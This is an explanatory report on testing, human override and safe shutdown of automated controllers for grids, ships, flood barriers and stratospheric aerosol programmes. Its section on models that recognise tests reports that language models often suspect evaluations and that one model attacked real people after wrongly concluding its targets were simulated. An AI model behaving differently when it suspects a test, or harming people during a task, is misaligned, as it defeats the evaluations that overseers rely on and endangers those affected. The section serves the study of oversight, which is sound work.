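A failure rate per order may also be the wrong target for aerosol injection, where the main danger is a mistake that repeats every month. Such a mistake usually comes from the design of the controller or its underlying model, so ten years of orders under one design amount to only about one test of that design.

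### Simulation, shadow operation and hardware tests

Simulation can supply any number of trials. An emulator that runs a scenario in seconds could test 2,500 years of monthly orders, or 30,000 orders, in minutes. But every trial would share the emulator's errors, so a perfect score would put an upper limit on the failure rate in the emulator but not on Earth.

Full climate models have fewer of these errors but are far too slow for this. In the last international comparison of geoengineering models, researchers chose the scenarios in 2015, finished the simulations in 2019 and published the first paper in 2021, according to Reflective's *Multi-scale modeling system*. Reflective proposes an AI-driven system that would run far faster and link particle formation, mixing behind the aircraft, stratospheric winds and the response of the wider atmosphere. A pilot would first connect particle formation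 to the large-scale winds to test whether the approach works. Reflective also wants separate emulators for effects on the ground, such as changes in crop yields.

Testers probably learn more from simulations by looking for failures than by counting successes in ordinary months. They can weaken the aerosol, add a volcanic eruption, ground the aircraft for a month or feed the controller a false temperature reading, and see what fails.

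The next step is *shadow operation*. The new controller receives live measurements and issues orders, but nobody carries them out, and the human operators or the old controller keep running the system. Engineers can then see how the new controller handles late or missing data and where its orders differ from the ones actually used.

Shadow operation cannot show the effect of the controller's own orders. For example, the controller with a = 1.6 and the hidden delay would recommend more cooling in warm years and less in cold ones, and each change would look reasonable, if rather large. The growing swings would appear only after its orders took effect.

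Hardware tests catch faults that an ordinary simulation leaves out, such as a computer that responds too slowly or a signal wired the wrong way round. Engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated power grid or barrier, so they can cut a cable or delay a message without endangering anyone. An aerosol programme would also have to test its aircraft and release equipment. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* allows one to one and a half years to develop the release equipment and one to two years to modify an aircraft for a first experiment.

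Infrastructure operators can then deploy a controller gradually. They let it run one building or substation, or give it only a narrow range of settings, and widen its authority as results come in. Google did this with data-centre cooling, and Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the old controller and the new one. This works because results arrive quickly and the old controller remains available.

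### Reflective's plan for staged aerosol trials

Reflective's roadmap, published in September 2026, sets out 45 research activities for deciding whether anyone could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly. Gruener (2026) explains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that the roadmap follows the logic of clinical trials, in which researchers learn all they can at one scale before moving to a larger and riskier one.

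| Phase | What it tests | Time | Cost | Estimated cut in uncertainty by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What models, laboratories and existing observations can show | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
| 1 | How particles form and grow, using small outdoor releases | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | How winds spread the particles around the globe, using a larger, sustained release | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
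| 3 | Whether the effects of a slowly increasing programme match predictions | Ongoing | Not yet known | No estimate |

The last column concerns how much the planet cools per tonne of sulfur. Estimates from today's models differ by roughly a factor of two, and Gruener attributes about 40% of the difference to how particles form and grow. If the reductions apply to the width of that range, an uncertainty of about ±33% would fall to ±25% after Phase 1 and ±11% after Phase 2. In the earlier example of a filter with two limits, no order was certain to be acceptable once the prediction could be off by more than about 14%, so on these estimates such a filter would become workable only after Phase 2.

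Research must pass a gate between Phases 1 and 2 and another between Phases 2 and 3. To pass, it must have meaningfully narrowed the projections and identified some scenario that would reduce climate risks. The next phase must also be expected to resolve uncertainties that still matter, and the systems to run it responsibly must already be in place. Otherwise, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops. Reflective leaves the exact criteria and the judgement to independent parties, who should agree on them before the next phase begins. This matters because researchers who have just spent years on one phase will usually want to go on to the next.

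Gruener stresses that reaching a decision on Phase 3 would take at least ten years and $370 million. The upper figures add up to 22 years and nearly $1.4 billion. The roadmap lists activities for testing the intervention, covering particles, climate effects, instruments and aircraft, but no trial of a controller to run it.

#### Why a harmless trial reveals little about the climate

The Phase 1 releases would total roughly 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. In simulations by Kravitz and colleagues, releasing about 0.9 million tonnes a year eventually cooled the world by about 0.06°C. At that ratio, releasing 10 tonnes every year would cool it by less than a millionth of a degree, while the global temperature naturally varies by about 0.1°C from year to year.

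Suppose researchers compare the average temperature over n years before a trial with the average over n years during it. If σ is the natural variation from year to year, the uncertainty in the difference is σ√(2/n). For the cooling d to be at least twice that uncertainty, they need

n ≥ 8(σ/d)²

With σ at 0.1°C, detecting a cooling of 0.1°C takes 8 years and detecting 0.05°C takes 32, because halving the size of the trial quadruples its length. A cooling of 0.1°C would require about 1.5 million tonnes a year, 150,000 times the total Phase 1 release, and most people would call that deployment. The real figures would be worse, because greenhouse warming continues during the trial and the ocean responds slowly.

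A small trial can test the steps that happen quickly. For example, instruments flown through a plume can measure droplet size even if the plume has no detectable effect on the climate. These measurements do not scale up perfectly, because doubling the injection less than doubles the haze, and a plume in clean air may develop differently from one released into an existing layer of haze.

Phase 3, the intervention itself, would therefore be the first real test of the climate response. Gruener describes it as a slow increase in injection that operators could pause, adjust or reverse. For years, they would increase the injection with little evidence about its regional effects.

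### Models that recognise tests

Testing before deployment assumes that the controller behaves the same way in a trial as in service. A simple feedback formula does, because it receives only temperatures, with nothing to mark them as part of a test. The assumption is much less reliable for a general-purpose language model, which a future system might use to read engineers' reports, compare forecasts or draft the monthly plan.

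The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

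Suppose a language model issues 30,000 simulated orders without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion makes it more careful, only the other 1,200 orders show how it behaves when it is not suspicious. By the 3/n rule, those 1,200 orders support a failure rate below 1 in 400, whereas all 30,000 would have supported a rate below 1 in 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to reach the lower figure, because 24 out of every 25 would not show how the model behaves when it is not suspicious.

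This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is in one, and might behave the same either way. It might also consider that possibility just as often in real operation, which would make the tests representative. To find out, developers have to measure how much the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic has some evidence that it matters. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But the company says little about the direction or size of the effect, according to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

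Mistaking a real situation for a test may be more dangerous for infrastructure than the reverse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, a model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that made this mistake in a grid control room could cut off power to a real district, believing it was an exercise.

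Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to treat the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have detected the test.

Shadow operation helps somewhat, because the model receives live data and has fewer clues that its orders have no effect. But a model with information about shadow operation could mistake real operation for it and treat its real orders as having no effect. It would be safer to use the language model only for advice and let a simpler controller issue the orders, since engineers can test that controller without having to consider whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

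## Human override of automated orders

Proofs, trials and safety filters will let some bad orders through, so most designs also rely on a person to stop them. *Human override* is a person's power to block, change or stop an order, with enough time and information to use it. A stop button alone is little use to someone who does not know that anything is wrong.

### Four kinds of override

| Kind | What the person does | If nobody responds | Example |
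|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each order | The order does not take effect | A ship's voyage plan, or a month's aerosol injection |
| Veto | Can block an order before a deadline | The order takes effect | Closing a flood barrier |
| Supervision | Watches the system run and steps in when necessary | The system carries on | Software that steers a ship away from collisions |
| Control of goals | Sets targets and thresholds, and can switch the system off | The system carries on | Load shedding on a power grid |

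*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three kinds of human oversight. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who supervises is "on the loop", and one who only sets objectives is "over the loop". A veto falls between approval and supervision.

The third column matters most in an emergency. If approval for one month's aerosol injection never arrives, the aerosol layer thins by about 8%, which operators can correct later. If a flood barrier needed approval to close and none came, the city could flood, so the Maeslant barrier closes unless its team intervenes.

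The time available limits the choice. A person has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide what to do and get the equipment to respond before the harm occurs. In the grid example earlier, the frequency fell to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, so nobody could review an order to shed load. People can only set the relays' thresholds in advance and try to keep the grid stable in the minutes and hours before. The Maeslant team, by contrast, had 19 hours. A panel could spend weeks on each aerosol order, but not years, because long delays would destabilise the feedback.

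Ships fall in between. Suppose a remotely supervised ship is heading for a shoal 3 nautical miles away at 14 knots, which gives it about 13 minutes. The alarm takes 2 minutes to sound, the operator needs 6 minutes to understand the situation and 1 to give the command, and the ship needs 3 to turn. That leaves about a minute to spare. If the software halves the ship's speed as soon as the alarm sounds, the time left before the ship reaches the shoal roughly doubles, from 11 minutes to 22, ignoring the time the ship takes to slow down.

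*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a system for ships in which an AI model acts after an alert and before any human override. The model chooses one cautious manoeuvre, or none, and briefly explains why, while the operator can still take over immediately. The system is meant to let one person supervise several ships, but the researchers evaluated it on only one. They knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several ships in realistic conditions.

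Time alone is not enough. The person also needs:

- a way to detect the problem
- enough understanding to choose a response
- the authority to act
- a working channel to the equipment
- a safer alternative to order

If each of these five were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be available together only 77% of the time. Understanding an order often requires more than reading the finished order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. For example, someone who sees only the aerosol tonnage ordered for next month could not tell that it came from a faulty temperature record.

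### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history hit eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). Operators in northern Ohio, where the blackout began, had more than an hour to act but did not know they needed to.

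The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. The control room still received measurements and could still operate the grid, but no alarm sounded when a line failed. Nothing in the system warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so the afternoon seemed normal to them.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

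A neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief failure on a major transmission line. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm to match the call and dismissed it as wrong or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41, that line and two other major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. An operator first told the computer staff about the alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after they stopped.

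The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. But an analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger for its grid-analysis software while fixing a fault, and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. Out-of-date information about another line then kept the software from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

The operators had the authority to cut off customers and most of the controls they needed, but these were useless because the problem went undetected. Later simulations indicated that reducing demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line loss that started the wider cascade.

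*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, blames the decisions and inaction of the people and organisations involved rather than the failure of the alarm processor. That is fair, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and its staff could have checked the alarms after the restart. But a heartbeat is also a cheap technical remedy. The alarm software sends a test signal every minute, and a separate device sounds if the signal stops.

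### How well people supervise machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alert, as in Ohio. Most of the recent experiments test whether people follow bad advice, and many come from medicine.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

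Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free advice, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

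Other studies find much smaller effects. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (7% of all assessments) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points overall and 10 among students.

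Findings on automation bias vary partly because studies use different participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts working on realistic tasks, and the studies with similar participants that did find it had much weaker evidence. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no knowledge or stake. This is mildly encouraging for control rooms, whose operators are experts and know what harm a mistake could cause.

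Military cadets were also less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public had an 18% chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment could not establish this because it did not assign people to West Point at random.

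#### Supervising a system that usually works

A good controller may be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote code. Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and in two others the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors whether they were sure would have been a poor safeguard. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those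 where they did not.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore improve vigilance only briefly, although the 11 tasks came from just six people. Across all the tasks, participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not.

None of these experiments shows how well someone takes over after months without a problem, which is the normal situation at a flood barrier. The sessions were short, and the participants expected to have something to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The figures are therefore better evidence that supervisors miss errors than of how many a particular control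 room would miss.

#### Loss of skill

Long supervision could also erode the skills that an override depends on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes oversight saturation, in which people receive so many requests for approval that they begin to accept them by reflex, then disengage, and may eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge the system. This account is plausible, but the paper presents a framework and does not measure how quickly skills fade. The direct evidence from Dissanayake and colleagues is anecdotal. One of the 12 people they interviewed before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

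The evidence that skill matters is better. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. If automation does erode skill, people are likely to miss more errors. The Maeslant barrier closes for a storm about once every ten years, so an operator might see three or four storm closures in a career. The annual test closure therefore gives the staff practice as well as testing the machinery.

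### Why most flagged orders are good

Even a skilled reviewer will mostly stop good orders if bad ones are rare. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is bad, and reviewers catch 80% of bad orders but wrongly flag 5% of good ones. Out of 100,000 orders:

- 100 are bad, and reviewers catch 80 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and reviewers flag 4,995 of them.

Reviewers therefore flag about 62 good orders for each bad one they catch, so fewer than 2% of their flags are correct. In a system that routes 100 ships a day, they would raise about five false alarms a day and catch a bad order every 12 or 13 days. A sensible dispatcher would soon start to discount the flags, and the catch rate would probably fall. If it fell to 39%, the rate at which people fixed hidden defects in the coding experiment, reviewers would raise about 127 false alarms for each bad order they caught.

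If every flag blocks an order, the review does more good than harm only when a bad order causes more than 62 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This could easily be true of an order to send ships into a minefield, but not of one that wastes a little fuel. A flag that only delays an order for a second look does much less harm, if there is time to wait.

At 12 aerosol orders a year, reviewers would wrongly flag a good order about every 20 months and catch a bad one about once a century. This assumes that bad orders are isolated accidents. If a design error repeated every month, reviewers would have many chances to find it, but they might also approve it every time for the same reason.

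Choosing which orders to review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second needed 29.6%, probably because the second gave better clues about which answers to check.

### When the override is the mistake

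In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

People may reject good advice at least as often as they accept bad advice. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, both cadets and members of the public failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed. Some may have been confident in their first answer, so this does not necessarily show distrust of AI. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but they were no better at accepting good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found cases in which clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost much of their trust after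 seeing an error even though the system was performing within its expected range.

Whether an override improves safety depends on how reliable the person is compared with the machine. The Maeslant barrier's software was required to have less than one failed closure in 10,000, and its designers assumed a human error rate of one in 1,000. Suppose the software met that requirement, and a supervisor corrected every failure but wrongly cancelled one good closure in 1,000. In 10,000 closures, the supervisor would prevent at most one failure and cause about ten. If the software failed once in 100 closures, the same supervisor would prevent 100 failures and still cause about ten.

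One solution is to make some overrides easier than others. A single operator could be allowed to close the barrier if the software fails to, while cancelling a closure would take two people. Reopening the barrier would need similar care, because river water can build up behind the gates.

An override can also serve private or political interests instead of safety. A port that loses money during every closure has a reason to press the barrier's staff to delay closing it, and a government might change an aerosol order to please voters before an election. The law protects a ship's master from commercial pressure in decisions about safety. Staff at a barrier or an aerosol programme would need similar protection, or rules that leave less to their discretion.

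### Making overrides more reliable

**Two-person rules** can reduce either missed errors or false alarms, but not both. If two reviewers make independent judgements with the error rates above, the results depend on whether one objection is enough to block an order:

| Rule | Bad orders caught | Good orders blocked | Good orders blocked per bad one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% | 62 |
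| Either of two can block | 96% | 9.75% | 101 |
| Both must agree to block | 64% | 0.25% | 4 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before blocking an order is sensible when a wrongful block is dangerous, but if a bad order would be catastrophic, it is better to let either reviewer block it alone. The second reviewer adds much less than these figures suggest if both look at the same faulty screen or one defers to the other.

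With **preset conditions**, people decide in advance when to intervene, rather than while they are tired, frightened or under pressure. An aerosol programme could hold any order that differs from the previous month's by more than 15% until someone has checked the measurements. A barrier team could call in a senior forecaster whenever two independent forecasts differ by more than 50 cm. These conditions need the same testing as any other fixed rule.

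Operators should log their reasons for overriding an order, and sometimes for accepting one. In the contrail trial described earlier, dispatchers' explanations revealed problems with the display that a count of rejected plans would have missed. Over time, a log also shows how often overrides were right. It might also discourage overrides made for political convenience, if someone outside the organisation reads it.

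Rehearsals give people practice with failures that rarely happen. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Some of this improvement may have come from practice rather than this feedback, but rehearsals also provide practice. Rehearsals should include broken alarms and missing data, as well as bad orders shown on a working screen.

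The design of the display also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, plus a traffic-light warning for each case. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error about 6 points). The warnings came from three other language models, so they would be less useful for a mistake that all the models shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when corrections took extra effort. An operator who can accept an order with one click but has to complete a long form to reject it will probably accept too many orders.

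### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity or water. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

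- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to approve every order. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires confirmation by two people, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

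These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they take effect in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover electricity and water supply, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply, and it deals with quality management rather than oversight.

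The requirement to remain aware of automation bias looks weak, because the physicians in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice. Helping people interpret the output may not be enough either. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve their decisions. Getting people to put more effort into checking the output works better.

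A study by European Commission researchers also casts doubt on oversight as a safeguard. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The researchers' report, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), calls for clear guidance on when to override. Control room operators probably need such guidance too, but the 55% figure does not carry over to them, because detecting bias across many job applications is different from noticing that a barrier has failed to close.

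The stop button in Article 14 poses a different problem for climate interventions. It is meant to halt the system in a safe state, but an established aerosol programme has no simple safe state.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, analyses the uneven split of responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can design a clear warning, but a grid operator decides how many screens each person watches and how long the shifts are.

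*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, proposes testing whether oversight works instead of assuming that it does. It acknowledges that people sometimes correct AI systems successfully. But in an experiment run by the researchers who wrote it, participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. An infrastructure operator could plant bad orders in a realistic simulation and count how many the staff stop. With 60 planted orders, a measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test should also include plenty of good orders, because otherwise staff who block everything would get a perfect score.

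## How to shut the system down safely

Stopping the software and stopping the physical process are different actions. Engineers who distrust an aerosol controller can block its orders within a minute, but another source must then direct the aircraft, because grounding them would gradually remove the cooling. A grid operator can switch off a faulty dispatch program at once but must keep the grid running. A safe shutdown needs a way to take control from the software and a plan for what the ships, gates, generators or aircraft do next.

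### Ships, grids and flood barriers

The simplest plan is to keep following the last order. How long that stays safe varies enormously:

| System | How long the last order stays safe | Condition in which people can leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Minutes near a coast, hours in open water | Stopped or anchored clear of traffic, with someone on watch |
| Power grid | Less than an hour | Running under local controls and human operators |
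| Flood barrier | Until the storm, tide or river changes | Open in normal weather, closed during a surge |
| Established aerosol programme | A few years | None with the aircraft grounded |

Stopping is dangerous in a narrow channel or within range of an attacker, so the voyage plan should specify a default action for each stretch of the route.

If the system controlling a power grid stops and its last orders stay in force, those orders quickly go out of date. Suppose morning demand on a 30,000 MW grid rises by 3,000 MW an hour while the power stations keep to a fixed schedule. A reserve of 1,500 MW would cover the gap for half an hour. Power stations can adjust their output to the local frequency without central software, which gives operators some time to take over. Shutting down the whole grid instead is unsafe, because hospitals and water pumps lose their supply and restarting is slow.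 After the 2025 blackout, Spain's operator needed more than 15 hours to restore its transmission grid.

A flood barrier can be dangerous whether it is open or closed. Suppose a river carries 3,000 cubic metres of water a second into 200 square kilometres of channels behind a closed barrier. The water inside rises by about 5 cm an hour, or 65 cm in 12 hours. If the software fails while the gates are shut, a simple rule could open them once the water inside is higher than the sea. That rule needs only two water-level gauges. Closing is harder to simplify because it relies on a forecast.

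### Termination shock

Termination shock happens because the particles disappear much faster than the carbon dioxide whose warming they mask. With the one-year lifetime given earlier, less than 1% of the layer is left five years after injection stops, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, set three conditions for a termination shock. The programme must be masking a substantial amount of warming, it must stop suddenly, and it must stay off for many months or longer. They suggest comparing the resulting warming with 0.2°C per decade, the fastest rate in an optimistic scenario of deep emissions cuts. Since only about half of the eventual warming appears in the first ten years, a programme masking 0.4°C could stop overnight and stay within that rate. The same reasoning gives rough figures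 for larger programmes:

| Warming masked | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time to phase out at 0.2°C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |

Continuing greenhouse emissions would add to the warming in every row.

*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) simulated an extreme case. Under very high emissions, aerosol returned the climate to roughly its late twentieth-century temperature from 2035, until its use ended in 2060. The world warmed by about 1.5°C in the five years after that. Over the first 20 years it warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975. After 30 years the rise was nearly 4°C, compared with less than 2°C over the same period in a simulation that never used aerosol.

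The warming was uneven, reaching nearly 8°C per decade in summer over much of the far north for the first five years. Global precipitation rose quickly, yet almost half the land area became drier. McCusker and colleagues point out that good harvests in some regions have often made up for bad ones elsewhere, and that rapid warming almost everywhere could remove this protection.

The simulation exaggerates warming in the first year or two because it removes all the particles at once instead of letting them decay. It also combines very high emissions with nearly complete masking of the warming they cause. Across the other emissions paths, stopping dates and climate sensitivities examined, the rate of warming depended mostly on the level of greenhouse gases. Cutting emissions therefore makes an aerosol programme safer to stop, as well as reducing the need for one.

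Wildlife would have little time to adjust. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, a 2026 overview, cites research by Trisos and colleagues in which species would have to move almost three times faster than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. Flying animals might manage this, but forests spread only as fast as their seedlings grow.

### Would a stop last long enough to matter?

The simulations show the effects of a permanent stop but don't estimate how likely one is. In many economic models, a stop is also permanent. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), for example, the programme has the same chance of stopping each year and, once stopped, never restarts.

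Parker and Irvine argue that a lasting stop is unlikely because there would be plenty of time to restart. The layer of particles takes more than eight months to fall below half its original thickness. SRM360 cites a 2024 study by Farley, MacMartin and colleagues in which a large programme interrupted for one year lost only about 20% of its cooling and then recovered it quickly. The loss of cooling is much smaller than the loss of particles because the ocean warms slowly.

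An attacker would also have to disable most of a large fleet. Parker and Irvine estimate that cooling of more than 1 W/m² would take hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, and any capable country could keep spares. They assume that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. At those prices, the United States or China could lose 70% of its economy and still restart for less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Political opponents would likewise have to prevent every other capable country from continuing the programme.

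In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) accept that a programme could survive a terrorist attack or a local disaster. They worry about a catastrophe that stops injection everywhere and keeps governments too busy to restart it. The resulting warming would hit societies that were already struggling to recover.

Tang and Kemp's examples include a severe solar storm, which could damage satellites, aircraft electronics and power grids on several continents for months or possibly years. In a nuclear war, smoke would first add to the cooling from the aerosol. Once both had cleared, survivors would face rapid warming. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments would restart a programme just because it was affordable. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, an extra three billion vaccine doses would have been worth an estimated $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production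 remained too low.

Parker and Irvine's economic calculation does not resolve this objection, because a solar storm that grounded aircraft for two years could cause a termination shock without destroying anywhere near 70% of an economy. But to cause such a shock, a catastrophe would have to disable or distract every capable country for well over a year, and Tang and Kemp agree that only "a true, dramatic, global calamity" would be enough.

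The probability of such a calamity is very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% for a large solar storm in roughly the next decade. At a constant rate, the chance would be 2% to 68% over 50 years, the time needed to phase out 1°C of cooling at 0.2°C per decade. They also cite a model estimate of 0.9% a year for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or 36% over 50 years. These are not probabilities of a termination shock, since some of these events might leave a country able to continue the flights, but they are too high to ignore for a programme that has to run for generations.

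*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, 2026) argues that optimistic assessments overlook harm caused by the speed of warming, including irreversible changes in natural systems. If that is right, the shock from a stop could account for most of the overall risk, even if a stop is unlikely.

### The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel

Shipping rules have already reduced one accidental source of cooling, the sulphate particles from high-sulphur fuel, which brighten low clouds over the ocean. On 1 January 2020 the IMO cut the permitted sulphur content of most ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to reduce air pollution, and sulphur emissions from shipping fell by more than three-quarters.

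Estimates of the effect differ by a factor of three or more. Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, simulated a global forcing of about 0.14 W/m², which warmed the surface in their model by about 0.05°C on average over the 2020s. Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.2 W/m² over the oceans alone, which is about 0.14 W/m² globally if nothing changed over land. Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, inferred about 0.5 W/m² from satellite measurements of how much more sunlight the Earth was absorbing, particularly over busy shipping regions.

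The dispute is largely about clouds. Satellites show that parts of the ocean have become darker, but cloud cover also changes naturally and in response to warming, so researchers can't tell from the measurements how much of the darkening came from cleaner fuel. They use models to separate the causes by simulating the same years with and without the rule, but the models may misrepresent how clouds respond to particles.

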